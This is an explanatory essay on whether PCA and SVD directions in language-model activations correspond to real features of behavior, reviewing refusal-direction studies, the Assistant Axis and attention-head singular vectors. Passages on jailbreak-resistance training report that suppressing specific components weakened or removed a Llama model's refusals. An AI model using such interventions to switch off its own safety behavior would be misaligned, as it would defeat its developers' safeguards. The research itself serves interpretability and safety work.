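# Are principal components of activation differences meaningful units of model behavior?

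## How directions are extracted from a model's activations

As a large language model processes text, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Some properties of the text, or of what the model is about to do, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output, have reported directions for refusing a request, lying, role-playing, and various moods and styles. They use these directions to monitor a model, by measuring how far its activations lie along a direction, and to steer it, by pushing the activations along that direction while the model runs.

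To find a direction, researchers compare the model's activations in two conditions and summarize the difference. One tool for this is principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along each. PCA dates from the early twentieth century, and Jeffrey Elman applied it in 1991 to the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The modern practice owes much to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed studying a model through its internal representations rather than through single neurons or circuits. *Representation Engineering* used PCA to extract directions for honesty, morality, power-seeking and emotion, among others.

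Researchers disagree about whether these directions are parts of how a model produces its behavior or summaries that would change with another method or set of prompts. Some of the disagreement depends on simple algebra, because the common methods can return different directions from the same data.

### Activations and contrastive pairs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn, and a readout step converts the final vectors into probabilities for the next token. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) writes the layer updates as A(ℓ) = B(A(ℓ−1)), where B is layer ℓ and A(ℓ) is its output. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, which has a few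 thousand entries in a model with a few billion parameters. Every layer reads from a token's vector and adds its results to it instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they usually look for directions there.

An activation reflects many properties of the text at once, such as topic, grammar, tone and position in the sentence. To isolate one property, researchers write a contrastive pair, which is two prompts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that property. In vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a widely used tutorial, one prompt tells the model to act extremely happy, the other tells it to act extremely sad, and both end with the same opening words of a reply, such as "I am". Subtracting the sad prompt's last-token activation from the happy prompt's gives an activation difference, in which the properties the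 prompts share largely cancel out.

The simplest method, *activation addition*, subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts and adds the result back into the model during generation, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes in its summary of the standard algorithms. But a single pair can differ in many unintended ways. "Happy" and "sad" differ in mood, but they also have different frequencies and associations, and the model may react to the two prompts in ways that have nothing to do with either word. So most work uses dozens or hundreds of pairs with varied endings, then condenses the differences into one direction.

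### Three recipes

The difference of means needs only two sets of prompts, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. Run both through the model, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, average within each set, and subtract:

u = (average activation with the behavior) − (average activation without it)

The sets need not match prompt for prompt. When no natural counterexamples exist, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behavior (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025). If a share p of the dataset shows the behavior, this gives (1 − p) times the ordinary difference of means, which is a shorter vector in the same direction. Some researchers also discard the length. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, divides u by its length and notes that the sign of the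 resulting direction depends only on which set is labeled positive.

This recipe is optimal in a precise sense. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) ask which single vector v, added to every negative activation, brings it closest on average to its positive partner. They measure closeness by squared distance, so they minimize the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², where h⁺ and h⁻ are the positive and negative activations of a pair. The solution is the mean of the differences, for the same reason that an average is the best single guess for a list of numbers under squared error. The theorem is about distances between activations, so it doesn't show that adding v will change the model's behavior as intended, or that v corresponds to anything the model uses.

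PCA of pair differences starts from contrastive pairs and finds the direction along which their differences spread the most. Zou and colleagues first design the prompts. To extract honesty, for example, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in the other, and follow both with the same statement. They then run the model and collect activations, by default at the last token for a concept such as truthfulness, and at each token of the response for a process such as lying. Finally, they subtract the activations within each pair, scale each difference to the same length and apply PCA. They call the first principal component the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. To score new text, they take the dot product of its activation with the reading vector, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

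The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since v and −v fit the data equally well. Researchers have to choose it afterwards using labels. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto v and reverses v if the negatives score higher on average.

The third recipe compares two versions of a model on the same prompts, usually before and after a round of training. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map, Wx + b, that predicts each activation after safety training from the activation x before it. If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits W − I into components ranked by strength, each pairing an input direction with an output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to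 one another, as are the output directions. Variation in activations along the input directions with the greatest strengths leads to the largest changes from training. The SVD leaves out the constant b, so if training had added one fixed vector to every activation, b would account for the whole change and the SVD would show none.

### What centering does to the concept

A similar loss can occur in PCA of pair differences, where it is easier to miss. For n matched pairs, let dᵢ be the difference within pair i and μ the average of these differences. μ equals the difference of means, because subtracting and averaging can be done in either order. The Alignment Forum post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* uses this identity to compute the class-mean direction for paired data by averaging the differences. Difference of means and PCA of pair differences can therefore start from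 the same vectors, and they differ only in what they do with them.

Standard PCA first centers the data by subtracting the average from every point, then finds the direction of greatest variance. Here the data points are the differences dᵢ and their average is μ, so centering removes the part that all the pairs share and leaves only how they differ from one another. In a good contrastive dataset, the shared part is the concept. Im and Li consider the ideal case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but there is no first principal component because the centered differences are all zero.

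The relation between the two versions of PCA fits in one line. Let C be the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all pairs, the matrix that *uncentered* PCA works from, and let Cov be the covariance matrix, which standard PCA works from. Then, as Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, sets out,

C = Cov + μμᵀ

Both versions return the leading eigenvector of their matrix, the direction that the matrix stretches most. For any direction v of length one, the formula implies that the average squared projection of the differences onto v equals their variance along v plus the square of the mean's projection onto v. Uncentered PCA ranks directions by this sum, while centered PCA ranks them by the variance alone, so the two scores agree only for directions perpendicular to μ. A software default can determine which version a researcher gets. Honeine points out that one standard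 PCA function in the statistics language R uses the covariance matrix, which gives the centered result, while calling the SVD function on raw data gives the uncentered one.

Zou and colleagues avoid the loss by multiplying the differences alternately by +1 and −1 before PCA. For processes such as lying, half the differences are then honest minus dishonest and half are dishonest minus honest. Their mean is about zero, so centering removes almost nothing, and C stays the same because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. Centered PCA on the flipped differences therefore gives nearly the same result as uncentered PCA on the originals. For concepts, they pair stimuli at random, which also balances the signs. But if two classes are equally common, half the random pairs come from the same class and contribute no concept difference. *EasySteer* offers a variant that makes the mean exactly zero. It measures both activations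 in a pair from their midpoint, so each pair contributes d/2 and −d/2, and the leading direction is the same as in uncentered PCA.

Without the sign flip, PCA can miss the concept. A blog post, *Two bugs in repeng*, documents a case in the library that accompanies the vgel.me tutorial. The positive prompt was fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") while the negative prompt varied across a list of baseline words, so only the negatives varied across the differences. The library's PCA returned the top principal component of the negatives, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones). This component captured the main way the baseline words differ and nothing about oceans. Directions from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the difference of means. The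 post rightly limits its claim to this setup. When the positive prompt varies too, the concept may be stronger in some pairs than in others, which leaves some variance along its axis even after centering. That is probably why the tutorial's own recipe, whose four listed steps include no sign flip, still produces vectors that make a model recognizably happy or dishonest.

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviors, including corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. On corrigibility, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 85.7 percent when steered with the mean difference and 64.3 percent when steered with the first principal component of the differences. In a plot of the activations, the positive and negative examples were separated in a direction nearly perpendicular to that component. Im and Li attribute the failure to a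 mismatch between the direction of most variance and the direction of the behavior. But the method as they write it has no sign flip, so the gap may be due more to centering than to any weakness of principal components themselves.

Centering can help when the part that all the pairs share is unwanted. The Alignment Forum post *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast* discusses methods for finding a truth direction without knowing which labels are correct. Each example appears twice, once with "label: positive" attached and once with "label: negative". The wording contributes the same difference to every pair, while the difference due to truth reverses direction depending on which label is correct. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the wording and leaves truth as a source of variance, which PCA can pick up.

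### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows how the mean and variance of the differences both affect uncentered PCA. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first tracks the concept, and every pair differs by 3 along it. The second tracks something unrelated, such as the formality of the wording, which differs by accident within pairs, as often in one direction as in the other. Four pairs might give the differences (3, 2), (3, 2), (3, −2) and (3, −2). Their mean is (3, 0), which points along the concept axis. The average squared value is 9 along the first axis and 4 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so uncentered PCA returns the first axis, the same direction as the difference of means.

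If the wording varies more, so that the second coordinate is 4 or −4, that coordinate's variance is 16, and the top uncentered component rotates 90 degrees to the formality axis. The concept has not changed, and the mean difference is still (3, 0).

| Variance of the unrelated property | Average squares along the two axes | Top component, uncentered | Top component, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 and 4 | the concept | the unrelated property |
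| 9 | 9 and 9 | arbitrary | the unrelated property |
| 16 | 9 and 16 | the unrelated property | the unrelated property |

When the unrelated property has a variance of 9, its axis ties with the concept's axis, and so does every direction in between. Uncentered PCA still returns a direction, but which one depends on rounding or on the algorithm's starting point. Exact ties do not occur in real data, but near-ties do, and they are almost as bad. If the unrelated property is normally distributed with a true variance of 8, the top component will lie closer to the unrelated axis than to the concept's axis in nearly one in five samples of 100 pairs.

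The concept never appears in the centered column because it has no variance. Flipping the sign of every other difference brings it back. In the first case, the four differences become (3, 2), (−3, −2), (3, −2) and (−3, 2), whose mean is zero and whose average squares are again 9 and 4. But this method returns the concept only if the concept has the larger average square, so when the unrelated variance is 16, it also returns formality.

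*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper on financial signals, gives the general rule, and the same algebra applies here. The mean is the top uncentered component exactly when variation along the mean is uncorrelated with variation across it, and the average square along the mean exceeds that along every perpendicular direction. In two dimensions there is only one perpendicular direction to compare, but a real activation space has thousands, and the average square along the mean must exceed the largest of theirs. The first condition can fail partially. Suppose the concept's strength has variance 1 across pairs, the unrelated property, formality, has variance 4, and stronger examples tend to be more formal, with a covariance of 1.5. The top component then tilts about 13 degrees away from the mean and becomes a blend of the concept and formality.

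When the first principal component and the difference of means align, the concept was the main source of the differences in that dataset. A mismatch is not enough to show that the behavior has a second feature, because the prompts may just have varied in some other respect.

### Five things "meaningful unit" can mean

People who call a direction a meaningful unit of a model's behavior may be making any of five claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

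The weakest evidence for a direction is that it separates the data it came from, with prompts that have the behavior on one side and prompts without it on the other. Henry measures this separation by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen prompts, a difference of means can separate two groups even if the labels are random.

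A direction is more informative if it predicts behavior on new data. Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three small sets of examples and used them to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 chat model, the directions reached between 57 and 61 percent accuracy. Standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, reached 32 percent, and asking the model to rate each answer in words reached 47 percent. Zou and colleagues used a few labeled examples to pick the layer and the sign, but none from the test. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth, but a direction can carry such information without influencing what the model writes.

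To test whether a direction influences behavior, researchers usually intervene on it in one of two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the vector. Zou and colleagues distinguish further between experiments: stimulating or suppressing the direction shows that it has an effect, removing it shows whether the behavior needs it, and restoring it after removing the concept altogether shows whether it is sufficient for the behavior.

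The fourth claim is that the model's later layers use the direction as a variable, meaning that they compute the behavior from the value along it. A direction may pass the earlier tests without meeting this condition. Similarly, opening a window in winter reliably turns on the heating because it lowers the temperature, even though the thermostat has no variable for windows. Supporting the fourth claim requires showing what the later layers respond to, and that they respond within the range of values that occurs in ordinary use, since a large artificial change may produce the behavior through a different mechanism.

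The strongest claim is that the direction belongs to a unique set that makes up the behavior. Statisticians would call such a set identifiable, meaning that no different set fits the evidence equally well. The tie in the example above shows that a set can fail to be identifiable even when the data determine the plane in which the differences lie. Measured behavior can also fail to single out one set. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean-difference and PCA vectors for several traits. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, an angle of more than 120 degrees, but their measured effects on the output barely differed.

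Researchers disagree about where the common directions fall on this scale. Pan and colleagues hold that principal components are features of behavior, so that even the smaller ones represent distinct things a model has learned. More cautious researchers regard a difference of means only as a useful tool for monitoring and steering a model. Others hold that real units exist but that variance is the wrong way to find them. They think finding these units requires either sparsity, as in sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions), or studying what the model's later layers compute.

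## The view that principal components are features of behavior

A researcher who computes a difference of means has to choose a label in advance and gets one direction for it. But a behavior such as refusal may depend on several factors, for example how harmful a request is and whether it is presented as part of a story, and the mean difference adds these together. Pan and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on refusal and argue that a decomposition can separate these factors, including ones that nobody thought to label. They regard the strong components of an activation difference as features, meaning properties that the model detects in its input and that affect its output.

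### What safety training changed in a Llama model

Pan and colleagues trained the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, some rewritten with known jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless ones. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to produce a given target output, and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one response to another. The average harmfulness of the model's responses to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

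The researchers recorded activations at every layer, at the position where the model begins its reply, both before and after training. They then fitted their linear map, Wx + b, by least squares. Apart from the constant b, the change due to training is (W − I)x, and the SVD writes it as a sum:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term works like a small rule, added by training, that takes the original activation's component along an input direction vₖ and adds a proportional amount of an output direction uₖ, with strength σₖ. Pan and colleagues treat the input directions as candidate features because they mark the properties of a prompt that the model responds to differently after training.

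Pan and colleagues count how many rules matter using the effective rank, the smallest number of components whose squared strengths add up to a chosen share of the total. If the strengths were 10, 3, 2 and 1, their squares would be 100, 9, 4 and 1, so the effective rank would be 1 at a threshold of 80 percent and 2 at a threshold of 90 percent. In the supervised version of the model, the effective rank was 1 at every threshold in the first ten layers, then rose to a peak around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO version, it kept rising to the end, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of outputs in DPO training. The supervised version's targets were labels that marked each prompt as safe or unsafe, so it had little variety to learn, and a single dominant direction just before the output is about what one would expect.

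The effective rank describes the fitted map better than it describes the model. Squared strengths match the variance of the actual change only if activations vary equally in every direction, and in language models they vary far more in some directions than in others. A component can therefore have a large strength and still contribute little, because activations vary little along its input direction. Activations in this model also have 4,096 dimensions, so fitting a unique linear map with a constant requires at least 4,097 independent examples. With one activation from each of the 2,600 training prompts, many maps fit equally well, and the components depend partly on which one the software returns.

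The first component still passed a meaningful test. Pan and colleagues used it as a simple classifier that predicts refusal when an activation lies far enough along the direction. They compared it with a standard refusal direction, which comes from contrasting prompts that a model refuses with prompts it answers. In later layers both directions predicted refusal with high accuracy, while in early layers the standard direction did better. Components extracted directly from a model's activations, without comparing two versions, failed to predict refusal. This supports the idea that the change due to training is the right thing to decompose. (Several components perpendicular to the first also predicted refusal, which complicates any claim that perpendicular directions do separate jobs.)

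*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), by a different group, found a similar structure with a stricter comparison. It applies SVD to activation differences between paired checkpoints (saved versions of the same model) while controlling for the chat template, the fixed markers placed around a user's message. After centering, the remaining differences still had several dimensions. So safety training appears to do more than add one fixed vector, though this result does not show what each dimension means.

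### What the smaller components respond to

The more ambitious claim is about the components after the first. Nobody chose them to match a concept, so Pan and colleagues needed a way to find out what they respond to. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes a number the network has computed and works backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it while keeping the total constant. In their version, this number is the squared length of an activation's projection onto the components being studied. Tracing it back to the prompt shows which words contributed most to a component, and tracing it back to an earlier layer shows which earlier components contributed to it.

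A handcrafted prompt that combines several jailbreak styles illustrates the results at layer 14. The first component at layer 25 largely determines whether the model refuses, and the last column of the table gives each component's relevance to it.

| Component at layer 14 | Words with the most relevance | Reading by Pan and colleagues | Relevance to the first component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
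| First | "divisive", "ideologies" | harmful subject matter | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| Fifth | the parts of "ChatGPT" | role-play | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | one family of adversarial prompts | 0.086 |

The negative value for hypothetical framing means this component works against refusal. These interpretations are plausible and fit the view well, since a single refusal direction would have hidden the distinction between a harmful topic and a suspicious framing. But researchers arrived at them by finding themes in lists of words. Role-play is a generous interpretation of a component that responds to the word "ChatGPT". Pan and colleagues justify it by noting that role-playing jailbreaks often mention ChatGPT.

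The sixth component has better support, because the study also includes an intervention on it. Suppressing it weakened the model's refusals of the associated family of adversarial prompts, but the model still refused other kinds. Suppressing the first component at layer 25 eliminated the refusals altogether. In both cases the model predicted ordinary text about as well as the original Llama model, so the interventions had not simply damaged it. The result for the sixth component is the study's best evidence that a minor component can be a feature, because the intervention had the specific effect expected from the component's interpretation. It does not show that the sixth component is better than a nearby direction that blends it with the fifth or seventh.

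The components also persist from layer to layer. In most layers, a component draws most of its relevance from its counterpart in the previous layer. For example, the first component at layer 20 comes mainly from the first component at layer 19. In early layers, components draw on several predecessors. After layer 15, the activations' accuracy in predicting refusal levels off, but the confidence of the predictions keeps growing. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model classifies the prompt by the middle layers and that the later layers strengthen the decision.

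### A theorem about the whole span

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect components to be features. They define a vector v as a feature direction for a property if, for at least one pair of contexts, the activations differ by a positive multiple of v and the property is more likely to appear in the output for the second context than for the first.

Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that training has converged to within a small margin of the best attainable value of the training objective. It concludes that every direction in the span of the training shift is a feature direction for producing the output that training rewards, meaning that each direction serves the training objective in at least some contexts.

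In their proof, Pan and colleagues suppose that some direction does not serve the objective, and remove it from the model's activations. The model's outputs on the training data stay the same, so its score does too. They take this to contradict convergence, reasoning that a converged model would not retain a useless direction. But because the scores are the same, the models with and without the direction are equally close to the optimum. The argument needs a further assumption, such as that training makes the smallest change that achieves its score. That is plausible for a short round of fine-tuning, but it is not among the theorem's premises.

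Even with that assumption, the theorem applies equally to every direction in the span, so it gives no reason to prefer the axes that SVD returns over any other axes for the same span. It also doesn't guarantee that a direction will mean anything to a person, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the theorem as a reason to search the span, and rely on the word lists and interventions to show that particular components are interpretable.

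The span is also limited to what training changed. Pan and colleagues expect it to leave out features that the model already had, such as the ability to recognize toxic content. Their finding that the first component responds to harmful subjects is consistent with this if the input direction detects something the model already represented and training gave that representation a new effect. In that case, the decomposition shows which existing features the model learned to act on, as well as any new features.

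### The Assistant Axis

Pan and colleagues interpreted the components of one model trained on one dataset. The case that components are real would be stronger if they recurred in models from different developers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that they do. They studied the characters that chat models can play, and where the default character, the helpful assistant, sits among them.

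They worked with three models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, they used five prompts that told the model to play it. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 responses per role. A separate language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it at all.

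The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the suitable responses to get a role vector. A role could yield two vectors, one from full and one from partial role-play, as long as each had at least ten responses. This gave 377 role vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen. They then subtracted the average role vector from each and applied PCA.

Centering does less harm here than in PCA of pair differences, where it can remove the concept itself. The average here blends hundreds of characters, so subtracting it leaves the differences among them, which Lu and colleagues wanted to study.

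A few components explained most of the variance among role vectors. Reaching 70 percent took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But on nearly 19,000 responses to real user conversations, the components of the role space accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

The first component was easy to interpret in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and similar figures were at the other. Lu and colleagues then projected the default assistant's activations onto the components. On the first component, the assistant was only 3 percent of the way in from one end of the range that the roles covered. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was at least 27 percent of the way in. This was a real test of the interpretation because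 the PCA had not included the default assistant, and the result supported it.

Lu and colleagues compared models by their role loadings, because each model has its own activation space and directions from different models are not directly comparable. For each model, they measured the cosine similarity between every role vector and a given component, then correlated these values across models. A high correlation means that the roles are arranged along the component in nearly the same way in both models. They repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as calm, flippant and methodical. Each trait vector was the mean activation for responses that showed the trait minus the mean for responses that avoided it, so the second analysis was strictly PCA on activation differences.

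| Component | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma with the others | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | near zero | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

For roles, agreement between the models drops quickly after the first component. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. The models have little in common by the third component, and Lu and colleagues put question marks on their labels for it. Trait components replicate better, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the top three. This result gives the most support to the view that smaller components are features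 too. Traits may replicate better because each trait vector is computed by subtracting a matched opposite, which cancels some of the incidental content that remains in role vectors.

Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, suggests in its summary of the study that the shared first component reflects "something generalizable about how language models organize their character representations". The data support this, but the study used the same list of roles for all three models. If a list contains many sober professionals and many fantastical beings, any model that can distinguish them is likely to have a strong component separating the two groups.

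The procedure also built some of the contrast into the data. Qwen had 463 role vectors for 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed two vectors, one from responses that fully adopted the role and another from responses that still identified as an AI. The same was true of at least 173 roles in Gemma and 102 in Llama. Likeness to the assistant was therefore bound to be one source of variance. The trait analysis does not have this problem, and its first component also runs from traits that developers encourage in assistants, such as conscientiousness, to traits they discourage, such as flippancy.

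Another comparison suggests that the axis exists before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lu and colleagues took responses written by Gemma's chat version and fed them to its base version, which has learned only to predict text. The top three components of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. We would expect some similarity because both versions read the same text, but the result shows at least that the base model already distinguishes the characters in much the same way.

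### Why Lu and colleagues recommend a contrast vector

Lu and colleagues found the axis through PCA but did not use the first component in their main experiments. They instead defined the Assistant Axis as a contrast vector, a difference of means that subtracts the average of the vectors for full role-play from the default assistant's average activation.

The first component and the contrast vector point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity was above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. This is far higher than chance would produce for vectors with thousands of dimensions. But a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, with about half of the contrast vector's squared length perpendicular to the first component.

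The first component is the direction in which the roles vary most, while the contrast vector runs from the mean of the roles to the assistant, so some gap between them is to be expected. If the assistant differed from every role in the same way, for instance by never claiming to have a body, this difference would not appear in a PCA of the roles, because the roles would not vary in that respect. The two directions are close only when the property that distinguishes the assistant from the average role is also the one that varies most among the roles.

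This held in the three main models but not in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of them. In that model, the first component did not clearly separate roles that resemble the assistant from roles that do not, and the default assistant did not fall at one end. Lu and colleagues also got ambiguous results when they steered the model's base version with the first component. They recommend the contrast vector because nothing guarantees that the first component will mean the same thing in another model. The abstract of the version of *The Assistant Axis* presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 no longer describes the axis as the leading component.

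Where the first component did match the axis, steering with it had similar effects on behavior. Lu and colleagues gave the models professional roles, such as economist or debugger, that they normally play while still identifying as an AI. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Steering with either direction made the models more likely to take on the new identity. Qwen, for example, invented birthplaces and years of work experience. So the component can change a model's behavior as well as describe variation in a dataset. It performed worse than the contrast vector only in activation capping, a safety technique that limits how far activations can move along the axis.

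Later work has reproduced the contrast vector rather than the component. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built an assistant vector somewhat differently, by subtracting five roles from the far end of the axis, and its cosine similarity with the published vector was 0.831. Vectors built in other languages were less similar to the published English axis, averaging 0.725 for languages with abundant training text and 0.604 for languages with little.

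### Singular vectors of attention heads

Neither study explains why a mathematical decomposition should find the features that a model uses. SVD always returns perpendicular directions, but a model's features need not be perpendicular. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) supports the view by giving a reason why singular vectors and features can coincide in attention heads, one part of a transformer. The paper concerns the model's weights, the fixed numbers learned in training, rather than activation differences.

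An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a score against the others, then gathers information mainly from those with high scores. If r is the activation of the token doing the gathering and s the activation of a candidate, the score is rᵀΩs, where Ω is a matrix of learned weights. The SVD of Ω splits the score into separate terms:

rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

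A term is large when r lies along uₖ and s lies along the matching vₖ. If each of these directions corresponds to a feature, the head can be described as a list of the feature pairs it detects.

Franco and colleagues first tested this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model represented 20 features in 10 dimensions, so they could not all be perpendicular. The training objective rewarded the model for reconstructing which features were present in a token and for having an attention head attend to the right tokens. Without the attention head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature appeared in the first token and another in the second. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with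 the two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

The result also held in a larger case with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect. All 40 relevant features lined up with singular vectors, and more important pairs had larger singular values. Snapshots from training runs suggest how this happens. The head first aligns its strongest singular vectors with the most important pair. The remaining relevant features then become perpendicular to that pair, which reduces interference when the model reconstructs its input, and the process repeats with the next pair. Training thus makes features perpendicular, at least those a head uses.

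In the accompanying theory, if there is one relevant pair of features, x₁ and y₁, the best Ω has a single component, with singular vectors proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. The matrices Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features spread through the space. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these matrices only rescale a vector, so the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁. An uneven spread tilts the singular vectors away from the features.

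A second theorem limits the tilt when the spread is nearly even, but its bound is informative only when a measure of unevenness is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using sparse autoencoder directions in place of the unknown features. They found values between 10 and 55, far above that limit.

They therefore stretched the toy model's features to match that range, and reported that the average cosine similarity between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is weaker support than it appears, because the toy model has only ten dimensions, and a random direction in ten dimensions already has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. The experiment also stretched the features along only one direction at a time, while real activations may be uneven in many.

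The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present in a pair of tokens, then only a few terms of the sum should contribute to the head's attention. They examined Pythia-160M, a small model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training, and looked at heads that earlier research had identified as important for completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Anna".

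Early in training, many terms contributed to each head's attention. By the end, one to four of the 64 terms in each head were typically enough to account for it. This count can overstate how few terms matter, because negative terms lower the total that the large ones have to reach. But a separate measure of concentration showed the same trend. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same, the concentration on this measure disappeared, so a few large singular values can't explain it and the particular axes matter. Some heads showed much less concentration than others, possibly because more features were involved.

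Other researchers have used singular vectors of weights to decompose model components. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to attention heads and the layers between them, then searched for the smallest set of singular directions that preserved a model's behavior on three simple language tasks. A sparse subset was enough, and in a task about gendered pronouns, changing the strength of single directions reliably shifted the model between "he" and "she". They concede that some directions remain hard to interpret. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) extended the approach to every head of Llama 3.2-1B, using a language model to describe each head's top three singular vectors.

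These findings do not automatically apply to activation differences. The matrix Ω is part of the model, and its singular vectors do not depend on the researcher's choice of prompts. The role vectors in Lu and colleagues' study come from a list of characters, and the matrix W in Pan and colleagues' study is fitted to recorded activations. Neither is an operation the model performs, so training did not directly push the model's features to align with their axes.

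### The case for a leading component

The combined evidence is strongest for the first component, where it rules out noise as the explanation. In both activation studies, this component had a clear interpretation and predicted something that was not used to compute it, and intervening on it changed the model's behavior. In the study of roles, it also recurred across models from three developers.

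Support for the smaller components is more uneven. Pan and colleagues linked one of them to a specific effect on behavior, but only in one model. Lu and colleagues found that the second and third trait components recur across models, while the corresponding role components mostly do not. They had not yet used steering to test what any of these components mean.

A component's rank is also a poor guide to its importance. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues found that the terms that contributed most to a head's attention often had some of the smallest singular values. A direction that is weak on average can still determine the outcome when a particular feature is present. So a researcher who keeps only the top few components may discard some that the model relies on for a given task.

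## The view that a difference of means is a useful handle and nothing more

Lu and colleagues found their axis with PCA but steered with a difference of means, which many researchers who build monitors and steering tools also use. Some of them make no claim about what the direction is. On this pragmatic view, a difference of means is useful for detecting a behavior or pushing a model toward it, whether or not later layers compute anything from that direction.

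In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single difference-of-means direction mediates refusal in chat models, and the method has been common since. It was among the best at detecting concepts in *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for steering and monitoring language models.

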